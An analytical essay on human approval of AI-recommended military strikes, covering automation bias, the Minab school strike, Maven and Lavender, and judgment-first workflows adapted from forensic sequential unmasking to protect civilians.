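# Making weapon operators assess a target before they see the machine's recommendation

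## What an approver decides and how a machine recommendation changes the task

Armed forces increasingly use software to identify people, vehicles and buildings that they might attack. Most of this software consists of decision-support systems, which analyse data and propose or rank targets or actions but leave the decision to a person. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes these systems from autonomous weapons, which can engage targets on their own. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) compared the two and concluded that both change the human role in targeting decisions.

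The approver is the person who must consent before anyone uses a weapon against a particular target. A recommendation is any machine output about what an object is or what to do about it. Examples include a ranked list of targets, a red outline on a video feed, a database label that reads "military", and a confidence score of 0.92.

Requiring an approver makes sense only if that person looks at the evidence and reaches an answer. The approver may instead look at the machine's answer, find nothing obviously wrong with it, and agree. Both cases look the same in the log, which shows a name, a time and a click.

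### From sensor data to consent

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, describe the decision to use force as a cycle whose stages include designating, identifying, tracking, vetting and approving targets, and note that militaries can use decision support at every stage. Armed forces name and divide these stages differently. An invented target, a warehouse on the edge of a port, illustrates the sequence.

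A targeting decision starts with sensor data, such as drone video, a satellite image or intercepted radio traffic. Software sorts this material and draws boxes around vehicles. A box is already a weak recommendation, because marking one lorry draws attention away from the others. Somebody has to judge how old the data are and which hours, or which side of a building, they leave out.

The next step is nomination, in which an analyst or a program puts the warehouse on a list as a suspected rocket store, perhaps with a priority rank. The approver must judge what evidence supports the suspicion, and whether it comes from one source or from several that all copied the same source.

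Identification means deciding whether the warehouse is a rocket store. The software may supply a label and a score, but the approver has to judge whether the evidence supports the label and what else would look the same from above. A cold store for fish, for example, also has lorries at night. Wes Bryant, a senior Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the imagery and first intelligence a targeter receives are "just the start" of the work.

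Then somebody estimates the harm to civilians. Software can model the effect of a given bomb, suggest a smaller one, and give a figure for expected deaths. The approver must ask where the count of people came from and whether it holds for the hour of the strike. The approver must also decide whether the expected harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage, which no program can settle by calculation. Shereshevsky (2026) observes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the law leaves broad discretion on this point.

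The approver sees a label, a number, a weapon and a proposed action together, and must judge them as a whole, including whether to strike at all. Shereshevsky stresses that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Forces often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they lack the means to attack every target.

Each stage carries over the answer from the one before. Someone who sees "rocket store" at the top of the file will interpret the lorries, the night traffic and the casualty estimate with that label in mind. Hiding only the final "strike" recommendation therefore conceals little, because the label has been in the file since nomination.

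### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and anchoring

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides automation bias, which is over-reliance on a machine's output, into two forms. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong output. For example, the software labels a warehouse a rocket store, and the approver consents even though the video shows crates of fish. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a system meant to flag nearby hospitals and schools shows no flag, so the approver never looks at the clinic next door. Better software does not remove the problem. The paper cites an earlier review in which people made more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

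Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, rejecting machine advice that should have been followed. Kahn and colleagues give the case of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgment. Shereshevsky, whose experiment on strike approval found no automation bias, argues that legal and ethical scholars have neglected aversion and assumed deference without testing for it. This criticism is fair and matters for design, because a procedure that only taught approvers to resist the machine would prevent some bad strikes and cause others.

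Anchoring is the tendency of a person's later answers to stay close to the first answer they saw or gave. Suppose the software estimates three civilian deaths at the warehouse. An approver who doubts that figure may raise it to five, when someone who watched the same video without seeing the figure would have estimated fifteen. The approver has not deferred to the software and may feel independent of it, but their estimate is still close to the software's.

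In a recommendation-first workflow, the approver sees the machine's recommendation before the evidence or together with it, and anchors on that recommendation. An approver who answers first anchors on their own answer instead, and may find it hard to give up even if it was hasty.

### Maven, Gospel and Lavender

The best-documented American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. In the 2026 war with Iran, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a given target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. So the system made recommendations at nearly every stage that the warehouse passed through.

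Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that staff can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program, and that work that once took hours or days now takes minutes. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, twenty people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the invasion of Iraq.

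On the first day of the Iran war, the system, with Anthropic's Claude model embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A single approver working through them for 24 hours without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. Nobody outside the command knows how many people shared the work, so each approver may have had far more time. The figure is still useful for judging proposed safeguards, because a step that adds two minutes per target would add little work at ten targets a day but would create a queue at a thousand.

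Speed would matter less if the outputs were nearly always right. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times after the war began, showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The version in use over Iran is newer and may well be more accurate. On the 2024 figures, an approver who always accepted the software's identifications would have been wrong more often than an analyst working without it.

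Outsiders cannot easily establish whether a person approves every strike. When asked whether a person always does, Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, answered, "I don’t have that kind of fidelity into it", according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems became widely known during the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender marks individuals as suspected members of armed groups. Shereshevsky illustrates the change in scale by comparing a human process that might find a hundred lawful targets in a year with an AI system that could generate fifty a day.

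The time people spent checking Lavender's output is disputed. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, from interviews with unnamed intelligence officers, that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and that an officer might spend about twenty seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Responsible Statecraft repeats this account and refers to "a few seconds of rubber-stamping".

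Kahn and colleagues consider the report that reviews lasted seconds likely incorrect. Drawing on later reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted, and therefore to rules of engagement that people had set. Outsiders cannot decide between the two accounts without published logs, and both could be true. A commander who accepts a lower confidence level sends more wrong names to the approvers, and the time for review limits how many of them the approvers catch.

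### The September 2026 hearing and the Minab school strike

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. This was very probably the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, whose notice is undated but lists documents from as late as 24 August 2026. The hearing's five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The witness list included nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir, which are best placed to say how long a review now takes.

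Oliverio's article links the warning to the strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead and cited grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March, Common Dreams reported at least 175 deaths, most of them children.

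News reports largely agree about the intelligence. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By 2016, fences separated it from the base, and satellite images showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on asphalt, and blue and pink walls (The New York Times, 2026). According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the targeting database. The Defense Intelligence Agency's target coding still labelled the building a military target when it went to Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

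The Pentagon's target-development platform also had built-in alerts for out-of-date intelligence, but they did not prevent the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify the intelligence, for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike. If the sources are right, officials skipped re-verification because they were in a hurry and the system let them. That would not be an error of omission, since the machine did give an alert, and it does not look much like distrust of the machine either.

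Accounts of the AI's role in the Minab school strike differ. In March, officials told The New York Times that they thought new technology was an unlikely cause, and Semafor's sources also blamed people. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg about old intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. David Petraeus, the retired general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. These accounts conflict less than the headlines do, since software can recommend a site because people left a wrong label in a database, and a person can then approve it.

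It is not known what the approver saw, how long the review lasted, or whether anyone compared a current satellite photograph with an old one. In March, Democratic lawmakers asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school and, if so, whether a human had verified the target. An outside general submitted a first version of the inquiry in April, and Central Command has held it since, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent. The inquiry had still not been published in late October.

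Semafor reported that without that comparison of photographs, reviewers working from outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military. An approver who used the same file and wrote down a judgment before seeing any recommendation would probably have written "military" too. Judging first helps only if the approver has evidence that the label has not already shaped. At Minab, that required a recent image and someone with the time to look at it.

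Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These changes may well catch outdated records, but the AI verification also gives the approver another machine output to accept.

### Five measures

Designers have proposed several ways to make approvers form their own judgment. A judgment-first workflow requires the approver to record an assessment before the recommendation appears. A cognitive forcing function interrupts quick acceptance of a recommendation already on the screen, for instance by asking a question the approver must answer before consenting. Adaptive automation returns some identification work to the operator during the operation when a specified condition is met. A two-person check requires two people to assess or approve the target before anyone acts.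 A mandated dissent role requires one team member to argue against the proposed strike.

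## Finding out whether approvers trust the machine too much or too little

All five measures affect right recommendations as well as wrong ones, because nobody knows at the moment of approval which ones are wrong. Suppose software makes 100 identifications, 80 of them right, and an approver accepts 76 of the right ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Under a new procedure, the approver accepts 60 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones. That halves the number of wrong identifications accepted, but the approver also rejects 16 more right ones, so correct decisions fall from 84 to 74.

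That may still be a good trade. When an approver rejects a correct label of "rocket store", the force loses a target, or loses a day while someone looks again, but rejecting a correct label of "civilian" can kill people. A unit therefore has to know whether its approvers trust the machine too much or too little, and on which kinds of output, before it chooses a measure.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The USS Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard, as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a more complicated account than Kahn and colleagues, who say the crew simply overrode the machine. The ship's Aegis system detected the airliner's Mode III transponder signal, a type civilian aircraft use, soon after take-off. But an operator also had a Mode II signal, which Iranian military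 aircraft were known to transmit, from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and he mistakenly attributed it to the airliner. The officer coordinating air defence accepted the match because Iranian military aircraft transmitted both signals.

That officer did try to check by having a sailor look in the published flight schedule. The sailor told him no flight was due. The room was dark, the schedule involved a change of time zone, and the airliner was running late. The captain then received a report that an Iranian F-14 fighter had taken off.

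The crew also got the altitude wrong. Officials cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Sources Admit Humans to Blame in Iranair Downing* said the crew told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the radar and tracking equipment had apparently worked properly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry found that the plane was at 10,000 feet and climbing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

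The equipment held correct readings, and the people reading it passed on wrong ones. On this evidence nobody dismissed a plain verdict of "airliner", so the case is algorithm aversion only in a loose sense, in that people relied on their own interpretation over machine data they should have believed. It also shows that an approver who thinks hard and orders a check can still be wrong when the machine is right. One disaster can't show how often this happens, and the only evidence on that comes from experiments.

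### Aircraft identification at West Point

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy in May 2025. The cadets used the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with part of the aircraft obscured and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds each. In each test round, the cadet answered, usually then received advice said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, all 25 or younger and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

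The main results cover AI advice in the five easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| "Rejected" right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following, in wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all 516 AI-advice trials, including those in which the error in question could not occur. For example, a cadet who received right advice could not follow wrong advice, but the trial still counts in the 516. The rows therefore do not show that cadets distrust good advice more than ten times as often as they follow bad advice, even though one percentage is more than ten times the other. The last row comes from a statistical model restricted to wrong-advice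 trials, and its rates are about twice as high, as expected if roughly half the advice was wrong.

A more serious problem is that the rejection figure appears to include cadets who agreed with the advice. Kahn and colleagues defined following advice as switching one's answer to match it, so a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer after receiving correct advice would count as having rejected it. If half of the 516 trials carried correct advice, 229 rejections would be 89 percent of those 258 trials. Cadets had got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, so most of these "rejections" were probably agreement.

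A rough correction assumes that cadets did as well in the test as in practice. In that case, about 200 of the 258 trials began with a right answer, leaving about 58 in which the advice could have corrected a mistake. The cadets changed their answer in about 29 of those, or half. The same arithmetic for the public, who got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, gives a correction rate of about a fifth. Accuracy under time pressure was probably lower than in practice, so these are only rough estimates. But they suggest that cadets may have been better than the public both at resisting wrong advice and at using right advice, despite the nearly identical figures of 44.4 and 45.1 percent. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

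The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice held up after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain it but say they cannot prove this. The two surveys were three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" as when told it was still in testing, while the young members of the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But chance decided whether each piece of advice was right, so the description did not predict the adviser's accuracy in this experiment. A vendor's assurance could sway an approver in the same way.

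Everyone in both samples answered before seeing any advice, so the study cannot show whether the order matters. That would require experiments comparing the two orders. The 8.3 percent rate was measured under a judgment-first workflow and is weak evidence about a unit whose approvers open a file that already contains the label. The study also left out errors of omission, since nobody had an opportunity to act when the machine gave no advice. Participants made a friend-or-foe choice from a single picture, with three known features to check and no consequences, which is a small part of approving a strike.

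The public sample came from a larger experiment. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants changed their answer after 23 percent of all advice, human and AI together. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent among those with the most. People who had done badly when practicing the task also switched more. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the higher rate in the middle group as automation bias among people who know a little about AI and overrate what they know. But the advice was right or wrong at random, so frequent switchers corrected mistakes as well as making them, and the switching rate doesn't measure error. For a military unit, the pattern suggests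 at most that a short introductory course on AI could increase acceptance of AI advice before it improves judgment.

### Strike decisions in Israeli and Australian experiments

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, comes closer to the approver's task. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, and the gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information about the recommendation closed the gap.

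This is the largest body of evidence from serving personnel, and it counts against the assumption that soldiers routinely defer to software. But the study compares human and machine sources, so the absence of automation bias means only that participants did not favour the machine over the human source. Neither the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, nor Shereshevsky's account gives the rate at which participants accepted wrong recommendations. If people approve 70 percent of the strikes that officers propose and 60 percent of those that software proposes, they prefer officers but may still be approving most of the software's mistakes.

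The same caution applies to the extra information, which made participants readier to approve what the software proposed. That helps only to the extent that the proposals were sound. The abstract also reports "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, from the Minerva Center at the University of Haifa, describes the project as an experimental survey with simulated decisions, so participants did not face a queue of real targets or a waiting commander. Shereshevsky himself warns that it is a single study with clear limitations.

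An Australian team did vary whether the machine was right. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, put 81 trainee officers in the role of a gunner protecting a patrol with a remotely operated weapon. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which somebody carrying a rifle, handgun, camera or phone approached or passed a member of the patrol, and could shoot or hold fire. Some clips had correct labels like those object-recognition software draws on a screen, some had wrong labels, and some had none.

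The labels made no statistically significant difference. In clear footage, 54 trainees decided correctly 78.6 percent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 percent with none and 75.9 percent with wrong ones. The researchers expected labels to matter more in blurred footage, which they tested on another 27 trainees. Those trainees decided correctly 72.2 percent of the time with wrong labels, 69.4 percent with correct ones and 66.7 percent with none. The gap between best and worst is about six decisions in 108, which is noise, but a group of 27 could also miss a sizeable real effect.

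What the person carried mattered far more. In the clear footage, the researchers' model puts the chance of a correct decision at about 94 percent for a figure in uniform with a rifle and about 32 percent for the same figure with an oddly shaped camera. The correct decision for the camera was to hold fire, so on this estimate most trainees shot. The researchers also write that trainees hesitated to pull the trigger, which is hard to reconcile with that number. Across these clips, correct labels brought no measurable improvement, though they may have helped a little in the camera clips, which the published model does not analyze separately by whether the label was correct. A unit that worries only about deference should also worry about this pattern, because some of the clips showed the right answer on the screen and the trainees mostly went by their own eyes.

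In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out that the briefing had told participants the labels could be wrong, which may help explain why they ignored them. Many trainees also said that after the first mistake they noticed, they stopped trusting the software, even when it was right. They also had plenty of time to look at the person themselves, which an approver often cannot do. For the warehouse on the edge of the port, an approver sees only a roof and some lorries, and the label may be the only thing in the file that indicates what is inside. The Australian result therefore applies best to a weapon operator watching live video, and much less well to someone approving nominations from a list.

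### Measuring a unit's own starting point

None of these experiments reproduces a particular unit's software, time limits and mix of targets, so the unit has to measure its own approvers' trust in the machine. Its staff can adapt the Australian design, using old cases in which later evidence has established what the target was. The cases should include plenty of civilian objects. Some should also involve a database that was wrong from the start, as at Minab, because otherwise the exercise rewards agreement with the database. Each case needs three versions: one with no recommendation, one with a correct recommendation and one with a wrong recommendation. Every approver sees each case once, in a version chosen at random, on the usual screen and with the usual time limit.

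Staff should ask for the approver's own answer before showing the machine's recommendation only if that is already the practice. Otherwise they would be measuring the judgment-first remedy instead of the current procedure. For the same reason, the briefing should describe the software exactly as approvers hear it described on duty.

Wrong recommendations must be fairly rare, because a test in which half the advice is bad will teach approvers to distrust it. If 20 approvers each assess 100 cases, with 10 wrong recommendations, 60 right ones and 30 cases with no recommendation, the test produces 200 decisions on wrong advice. At two minutes a case, this takes each approver a little over three hours. A much smaller exercise gives a much less precise estimate. If approvers accept 5 wrong recommendations out of 50, the true rate could be anywhere between about 3 and 22 percent. If they accept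 20 out of 200, the range narrows to about 6 to 15 percent, though in practice it is somewhat wider because each approver's answers tend to resemble one another. Seeding errors in routine training can add to the count over time, but it has its own difficulties.

Asking approvers how much the software influenced them is no substitute for measuring it. In the Australian experiments, most trainees felt sure of their decision even when it was wrong. When the footage was blurred, trainees said in 22.1 percent of responses to wrong labels that the label had helped.

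The results come down to the share of correct decisions in each condition: N with no recommendation, R with a right one and W with a wrong one. If W is far below N, approvers are following bad advice. If R is barely above N although approvers working alone make plenty of mistakes, they are ignoring good advice. Both can be true of the same people. Where the software is right a fraction p of the time, their overall accuracy with it is

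p × R + (1 − p) × W

and the software helps only if p is greater than (N − W) / (R − W).

Suppose, as an invented but plausible example, that approvers are correct 70 percent of the time without the software (N), 90 percent when they see a correct recommendation (R) and 45 percent when they see a wrong one (W). Showing them the recommendation would then improve their accuracy only if the software is right more than 56 percent of the time. At the 60 percent that Pentagon data gave for Maven in 2024, approvers would be correct 72 percent of the time, barely better than without it. At 30 percent, roughly Maven's level in bad weather, they would fall to 58.5 percent, well below their accuracy alone.

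These averages treat every error alike, so the staff should also count separately the civilian objects that approvers agreed to strike and the military ones they passed over. To catch errors of omission, the staff should include cases where the system failed to flag a nearby clinic. They could also include cases where the display is correct but a colleague's spoken report contradicts it, as happened aboard the Vincennes.

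The unit can then repeat the exercise with a proposed measure in place. Suppose the measure raises W from 45 to 60 percent and lowers R from 90 to 80 percent. Overall accuracy stays at 72 percent if the software is right 60 percent of the time, drops from 85.5 to 78 percent if it is right 90 percent of the time, and rises from 58.5 to 66 percent if it is right 30 percent of the time. The same measure, used by the same approvers, lowers accuracy with good software and raises it with bad software, so a unit's result may no longer hold after a software update.

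## Recording the operator's judgment before the recommendation appears

Designers of a judgment-first workflow have to decide how to keep the machine's answer out of the evidence and what should happen when the approver's own answer differs from it. Forensic scientists have worked on both problems for years, and their procedure is the closest developed model.

### Linear sequential unmasking

A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene, often smudged, with a clean print from a suspect. An examiner who starts from the clean print may find features in the mark that are not there, according to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*. Sequential unmasking, which a group of forensic scientists proposed in 2008, therefore requires the examiner to document an analysis of the mark before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may then revise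 that analysis without limit but must record every change.

Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, considered this too loose, because a change can come from bias even if the examiner documents it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, requires the examiner to state a confidence level with the first analysis and restricts later changes. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to the first analysis but delete nothing. It could also base the restriction on confidence, so that an unsure examiner could revise fairly easily, but a change to a confident judgment would need blind review by another examiner or be forbidden.

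The letter proposes a procedure but reports no trial of it. It cites an FBI study of a wrong identification in which the examiner had substantially revised the first analysis after seeing the reference print. The procedure should catch this kind of revision, but the study covers only one case.

An expanded version orders all the case information, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant, as *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) adapted it for casework. But the review *Decision-making at the crime scene* found it still unclear how investigators could apply the method at a crime scene. Approving a strike is more like working at a crime scene than in a fingerprint laboratory, because information arrives from several people at once and the possible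 target may drive away.

### A truck near a market

Suppose a drone films a truck with a covered load in a side street behind a market. The software labels it a mobile rocket launcher, with a confidence score of 0.91, and queues it for approval.

Someone who takes no part in the decision prepares the file. The approver gets four minutes of raw video, a dated satellite image and a map. The label, the red box, the score, the priority rank and the proposed weapon stay hidden. The video shows the whole street, and the form asks about all three vehicles in it, so nothing singles out the truck.

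The form asks what each vehicle is. It does not ask whether one of them is a launcher. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, recommends the same wording for people who try to identify someone in crime footage: investigators should ask whether they recognise anyone, without naming a suspect to look for. For the truck, the approver's answers and the software's output might compare like this:

| | Approver's entry, made first | Software's output, shown afterwards |
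|---|---|---|
| Identity | Goods truck, possibly a launcher | Mobile rocket launcher |
| Confidence | 65 percent | 0.91 |
| Deciding features | Two men unloading sacks; no stabilising legs | Long tube under the cover |
| Civilians present | At least 12, probably more under the awnings | 3 |

The deciding features matter most, because they show what the approver looked at. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, proposes a similar safeguard, in which the person authorising a strike must state in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now. If they cannot, the strike is paused. He also warns that under pressure such steps can come to be done by rote. An approver who writes "vehicle matches profile" forty times a day is no longer explaining why each target meets the criteria.

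When the approver submits the form, the system records the time and locks the entry. Approvers must be free to write "cannot tell", because a forced guess is worth little. The unit should treat that answer as a disagreement with the machine, or people in a hurry will type it just to reach the recommendation.

The recommendation then appears beside the entry. The software has picked out a long tube that the approver missed. Under this unit's rule, nobody strikes while the two identifications differ, and the drone makes another pass. From a lower angle, the tube turns out to be a bundle of poles for market stalls. The approver adds a note about the poles, leaves the first entry unchanged, and rejects the target. The log keeps the first entry, the recommendation, the new video, the note and the decision, each with its time and author.

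If the second pass had shown a launch rail, the approver could have changed "goods truck" to "launcher". At 65 percent confidence, Dror and colleagues' approach would allow that change fairly easily. At 95 percent, the change would go to another officer who had seen neither answer. The approver would still have to decide whether the launcher justified a strike with at least 12 civilians nearby, four times the software's count. It is safer to use the higher count until someone explains the difference.

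### Rules for disagreements

A unit should set a rule in advance for cases where the operator's judgment and the machine's recommendation differ. Otherwise the approver has to settle each disagreement while the recommendation is on the screen and perhaps a commander is waiting, and can easily give way.

In a hypothetical case, the software nominates 100 objects as targets, of which 80 are military and 20 are civilian. Before seeing its recommendations, approvers judge 60 of the military objects and 5 of the civilian ones to be military. They therefore disagree with the software about 35 objects, 20 military and 15 civilian.

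| Rule for the 35 disagreements | Assumption | Military objects struck | Civilian objects struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver may revise freely | Approver gives way four times in five | 76 | 17 |
| No strike | None needed | 60 | 5 |
| Escalation to a second officer | Second officer judges without seeing either answer, and as accurately as the first | 75 | 9 |
| More sensor time | The second look gives the right answer four times in five | 76 | 8 |

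Letting operators freely revise their judgment after seeing the recommendation removes most of the benefit of judging first. Refusing to strike protects civilians best but leaves 20 lawful targets unstruck. That is tolerable when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, but not when it is an incoming missile. Talbert accepts that safeguards must be relaxed when a delay of seconds can determine who survives.

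The figure for escalation is optimistic, because two officers will often make the same mistake about the same truck. This is more likely if the second officer sees the earlier answers. Dror argues that a checker who knows the first result tends to repeat whatever caused the error, and he cites an Oregon court that in 2024 excluded testimony about such a check. More sensor time does best in the table, but only because the second look is assumed to be good, and in practice cloud may hide the street or the drone may be needed elsewhere.

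For strikes that can wait, the sensible rule combines two of these, with no strike by default and a second look whenever a sensor is free. Escalation is then only for cases that the second look does not settle. None of the rules helps with the 5 civilian objects that both the approver and the software classified as military, because the rules apply only when the two disagree.

### How the machine's answer leaks into the evidence

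Even with every label hidden, the approver in the truck case knew that the software had nominated something in that street. If 80 of every 100 nominations are right, an approver who knows this starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the object is military. Suppose the approver then sees men unloading sacks, which is twice as likely beside a goods truck as beside a launcher. The odds fall to 2 to 1, so there is still about a 67 percent chance that the object is a launcher.

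That reasoning is sound, but the operator's answer is now partly based on the machine's nomination. A commander who takes it as independent confirmation counts the nomination twice. Dror describes the same mistake in court. A DNA examiner knows that an eyewitness has identified the suspect, and the jury then treats their testimony as independent evidence.

Other cues reveal more about the recommendation. A video frame centred on the truck shows which vehicle the software picked, and a list sorted by priority shows how highly it ranked each one. A written summary may state the conclusion, such as "vehicle consistent with launcher activity". Dror wants jurors to hear a recording before they read the transcript, and an approver who knows the language could likewise listen to an intercepted call before reading a summary of it.

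Scores can change what people see. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports experiments in which participants compared an unknown offender's face with candidates from a simulated search. They judged a candidate to look more like the offender when they believed the technology had rated that candidate a closer match, although the researchers had assigned this information at random. In that task, 74 percent of participants identified one of the candidates as the offender, though all the candidates were presumably innocent. Some would have made that mistake without any score, so the 74 percent does not measure the score's effect. Trained analysts may also be less influenced by scores. Still, if an approver sees a score of 0.91 before watching the video, a truck could well look more like a launcher to them.

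The fingerprint unit described in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* is considering removing the computer's match score and shuffling its list of candidates. The paper calls for more research on whether these remedies work. A targeting unit could do both, and could use the same frame size for every object. However, shuffling could put a target that is about to leave near the bottom of the list.

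Talbert proposes a weaker version, in which the analyst sees the recommendation immediately but sees the confidence score only after recording a judgment. This removes one number that could anchor the judgment. But the analyst still reads "rocket launcher" before watching the video, so the judgment still doesn't come before the recommendation.

### The triage trap

Hiding the recommendation does not bring back objects and explanations that the software has already discarded. The software searches the sensor data and passes on what it ranks highest, so it has narrowed the choice before a commander takes part. Talbert calls this the triage trap and distinguishes it from automation bias, because the commander never sees an alternative and can only approve or refuse the single option shown.

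Talbert's example comes from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. An AI system watching hotel cameras missed a role-player who left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. Nothing had malfunctioned, but the system had given that camera a low priority and promoted feeds with more confident matches. After another sensor picked up signs that the person had left, an analyst rewound the video and recognised an uneven walk. Talbert offers the episode as an illustration, and a single exercise cannot show how often such misses happen.

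Someone has always had to filter information about targets. No commander ever looked at every truck in a city, and human analysts discard most of what they see. But some omissions are less acceptable than others. If the software leaves out a real launcher two streets away, the force misses a target, whereas leaving out a report that the truck belongs to a vegetable trader may lead the approver to consent to killing the trader.

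Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when a system must present competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty. In the truck example, the file would include the software's second-best explanation and the reports that counted against its first explanation. Because both are also machine outputs, they should appear only after the approver's entry is locked.

### Mixing in unflagged objects

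The evidence line-up, a method from forensic laboratories, may offer an answer to the queue problem. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes the method, in which the examiner must find the right match among foils. A targeting unit could similarly mix nominated vehicles with vehicles the software had passed over, without telling the approver which were which.

Suppose it adds 100 unflagged vehicles to the 100 nominations, and 5 of the added vehicles are military. Then 85 of the 200 vehicles are military, compared with 80 of the original 100. After the video of men unloading sacks, the chance of a launcher is now 27 percent, down from 67 percent. If an approver still writes "launcher", that judgment depends much less on the vehicle being in the queue. The added vehicles also provide a sample of what the software discards, which gives some protection against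 the triage trap, though not much when military vehicles are rare, because 100 random trucks may include none.

The method has drawbacks beyond the extra reviewing time. The added vehicles must be plausible, since approvers will soon learn that a school bus is never a nomination. Dror also notes that people more often miss things that are rare, so a queue full of ordinary trucks may make approvers overlook launchers. And if an approver marks an unflagged truck as a launcher, that entry should go to analysts as a new lead and should not itself be able to trigger a strike.

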